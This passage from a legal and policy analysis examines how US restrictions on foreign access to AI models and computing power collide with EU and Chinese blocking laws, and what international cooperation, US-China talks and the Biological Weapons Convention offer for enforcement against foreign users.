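China's laws are broader. The State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in March 2025 and issued two further decrees in spring 2026. According to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies can face investigation, trade restrictions and investment bans under Decree 834. Decree 835 concerns foreign laws that China considers improperly applied outside their own territory. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) concludes that the decrees mostly organise and extend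 tools China already had.

| Law | When it applies | What a refused customer can do | Known use over AI or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Blocking Statute, 1996 | The American law is in the annex | Sue for damages | None |
| China's blocking rules, 2021 | The commerce ministry has issued an order against the foreign measure | Sue whoever obeys the measure | None |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021 | A foreign state discriminates against Chinese people or companies | Sue for damages and an end to the refusal | A warning over Huawei's chips |
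| China's Decree 835, 2026 | The government has identified the foreign measure as improper | Sue for damages and an end to the refusal | None |

China's commerce ministry issued the warning in the table in May 2025, just after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures could be breaking Chinese law.

China's commerce ministry issued its first order under the country's 2021 blocking rules on 2 May 2026. It told Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with US sanctions on five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

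On 30 November, three US departments and agencies warned American companies that China might seize their assets if they obeyed US sanctions or export controls, and might stop some of their staff from leaving the country, Sky News Arabia reported. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that its laws were defensive and that companies operating lawfully had nothing to fear. In the same statement, reported by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the ministry condemned the American rule on remote computing power, but it does not appear to have issued an order against the rule.

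### A company caught between two laws

Suppose a Singapore company with an office and a bank account in Shenzhen runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H100 chips there to an AI company in Shanghai. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million, above the American threshold of 12 million, so the Singapore company applies for a licence, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses.

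If the operator keeps serving the customer, it may lose its supply of American chips. If it stops, the Shanghai company can sue in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, arguing that the American rule discriminates against Chinese companies. The risk grows if Beijing identifies the rule as improper under Decree 835. Officials could then put the operator on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze its Shenzhen account and refuse its managers visas. Reed Smith notes that they could also apply these measures to other companies the operator controls.

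The operator could reduce the rental to 757 chips to bring it below the American threshold, but the customer could still sue over the other 243. The operator could also let the contract expire and give the chips to someone else for commercial reasons. That is safer than cancelling early with a letter that cites American law, though a court might still question the stated reason, as the EU's judges did in the Bank Melli case.

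An operator that can't satisfy both governments will probably obey the one that can hurt it more. For most data centres that is the United States, because they need new chips. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so Chinese courts have little hold over them. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon do business there, so they are more exposed.

A narrower American ban would cause fewer of these conflicts. Under Decree 835, Chinese officials must consider whether a foreign measure violates international law and whether the country behind it has an appropriate connection to the conduct. They could easily object on those grounds to a rule that stops a translation company from renting chips. It would be harder to object to a rule that stops a customer from making biological weapons, which China has promised by treaty to prohibit. But the decree also lets officials consider any other factor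 they think relevant.

### Allied reactions to the June shutdown

No ally appears to have used a blocking law against the June order, but several politicians treated it as a reason to depend less on the United States. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron raised the subject at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

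French politicians from opposing parties took the same view. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French AI company Mistral, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the order showed why Europe needed more technological independence and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

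Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was instead a contested safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. His main evidence is that officials had earlier demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models from everyone.

Christakis also examines the other powers the US government might have used. The emergency-powers law requires a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, so it fits poorly when Americans use an American model. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing companies to produce things, and no American agency can recall an AI model as it might a drug. That left export law, which distinguishes Americans from foreigners. The European Union has had a more suitable power since August 2026, when the Commission became able to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw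 a general-purpose model, whatever the nationality of its users.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the United States has shown that access to AI "is a foreign policy lever" it can pull alone, immediately and without meaningful recourse for anyone affected.

Christakis and Rostoum can both be right, because Christakis mainly discusses what officials intended and Rostoum what they turned out to be able to do. On intention, the evidence favours Christakis. A government using leverage usually wants something in return, and nobody seems to have asked Europe for a concession. The best evidence against him is that in late June, Commerce restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations while allied security teams were still waiting. By then officials were choosing between Americans and foreigners, and they could no longer blame Anthropic's inability to check nationality.

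Other suppliers saw the order as an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model two days later, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. They consider both to be responses to the order, though the models must have been in preparation before it.

Real independence is much harder to achieve. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, according to National Law Review, and many national projects start from an American or Chinese model. Rio's model, Singapore's main national model and one from the United Arab Emirates are all built on Alibaba's Qwen. A hospital in Lyon that moves from Claude to a downloaded Qwen model is not a security threat, but if enough customers do the same, American providers will see less of the world's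 AI use and have fewer accounts to close. That may be the June order's most lasting harm to enforcement.

### What help can other governments give?

A foreign government can arrest a suspect, collect evidence, restrict its own exports and pass on warnings.

Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so it suits weapons offences better than breaches of an access restriction. Suppose the United States barred foreigners from using a model but still let Americans use it. A French engineer who got an American friend to query the model for him would probably break no French law, so France would have no basis for extraditing him.

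Countries collect evidence for each other through mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to the justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad, and officials there get a court order for the records. The process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer these requests.

American prosecutors can get an American provider's records at home, but they need foreign help to gather evidence about a suspect abroad, such as his messages, bank statements and laboratory. If Brazil wants to prosecute a Brazilian extremist who used Claude, it needs American help to get the conversations, which are stored in the United States. Britain and Australia have agreements with Washington that let their investigators send orders for data on serious crimes directly to American companies, but most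 countries have no such agreement.

The United States has legal-assistance agreements with China and Russia, but either side can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security. A 2018 Chinese law also forbids people and organisations in China from giving evidence for foreign criminal cases without official approval. A UN cybercrime convention, which more than 60 states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, would cover electronic evidence of serious crimes generally. It needs 40 ratifications and does not appear to be in force.

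If countries had matching export controls, a user blocked in one country could not turn to a supplier in another. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that end-use controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can already cover AI software and technology. Beyond those controls, governments interpret the common rules differently. For example, they disagree about when software is "specially designed" for a weapon, and they have no agreed standard for which military uses of AI deserve the strictest treatment.

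The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, is the main forum for agreeing on lists of military and dual-use goods. It decides by consensus and includes Russia but not China, so the United States has also worked with smaller groups. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines after American pressure. That worked because only a few companies make the machines. Allies have few closed AI models of their own to control, and could help more by acting against resellers on their territory. No ally appears to have copied either the June order or the November rule on computing power.

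Warnings about misuse spread faster than formal evidence because nobody has to prepare them for a trial. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic alerted the authorities and other AI companies without waiting for a treaty request. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats. But these arrangements are voluntary, and no international system seems to require a provider in one country to warn the government of another.

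### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that they did not settle what counts as an incident or who would answer a report.

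The United States and China would each first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. A commentary from a Chinese state-media account, carried by 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested a similar agenda for the two countries' AI talks in November. It also called for deadlines and for consequences when a government fails to report.

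Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned only keeping AI under human control and included no military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that it took place.

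An incident channel between the United States and China could help with private users. If an American provider noticed someone in Chengdu planning to release a pathogen, Chinese police could reach him within hours and would have good reason to do so. If he worked at a military institute, the same message would alert his employer that the provider had noticed him, and the institute could move the work to a Chinese model. American officials would therefore have to decide whether a user was private or state-linked before using the channel.

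### When the foreign state is the user

If a foreign government is using the model, or protecting someone who is, its police and courts will not help enforce the ban. The remaining remedies are between states.

A government can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, freezing talks or refusing to sell chips, without showing that the other state broke international law. It must show this before taking countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its duties under a treaty with that state. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the other state complies.

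A foreign army that uses Claude to design an artillery shell violates Anthropic's terms and perhaps American law, but it probably doesn't breach any duty it owes the United States under international law. The United States could cut off the country's supply of chips, but without a breach it could not justify countermeasures. A state breaches international law if it makes biological weapons or knowingly lets a private group make them on its territory. If a contractor did the work, the accusing state would also have to show that the accused state instructed, directed or controlled the contractor, or at least failed in its duty to stop the work.

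Nearly 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, promising never to develop or hold biological weapons and never to help anyone else make them. The promise not to help others gives a government a reason in international law to stop its own AI companies from helping a weapons programme abroad.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. By contrast, an international organisation in The Hague inspects declared chemical weapons sites, and any party to the chemical weapons treaty can request a surprise inspection of another.

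A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can ask for a consultation among the parties or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022 with accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The consultation ended without agreement. In the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The evidence for Russia's claims was poor, but even a well-founded complaint against Russia or China would face a veto. The UN Secretary-General can send experts without the Council's approval, but only to investigate reported use of biological or chemical weapons, not their development.

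A state can hide a breach for more than a decade, as the Soviet Union did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Convention. No such system appears to be operating. A provider's records might already give investigators dated requests from people inside the suspected laboratory, which they lacked in 1979. But like the chikungunya records, they might describe work that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon. Investigators would have to visit the laboratory to find out which, and the Convention does not oblige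 the host government to let them in.
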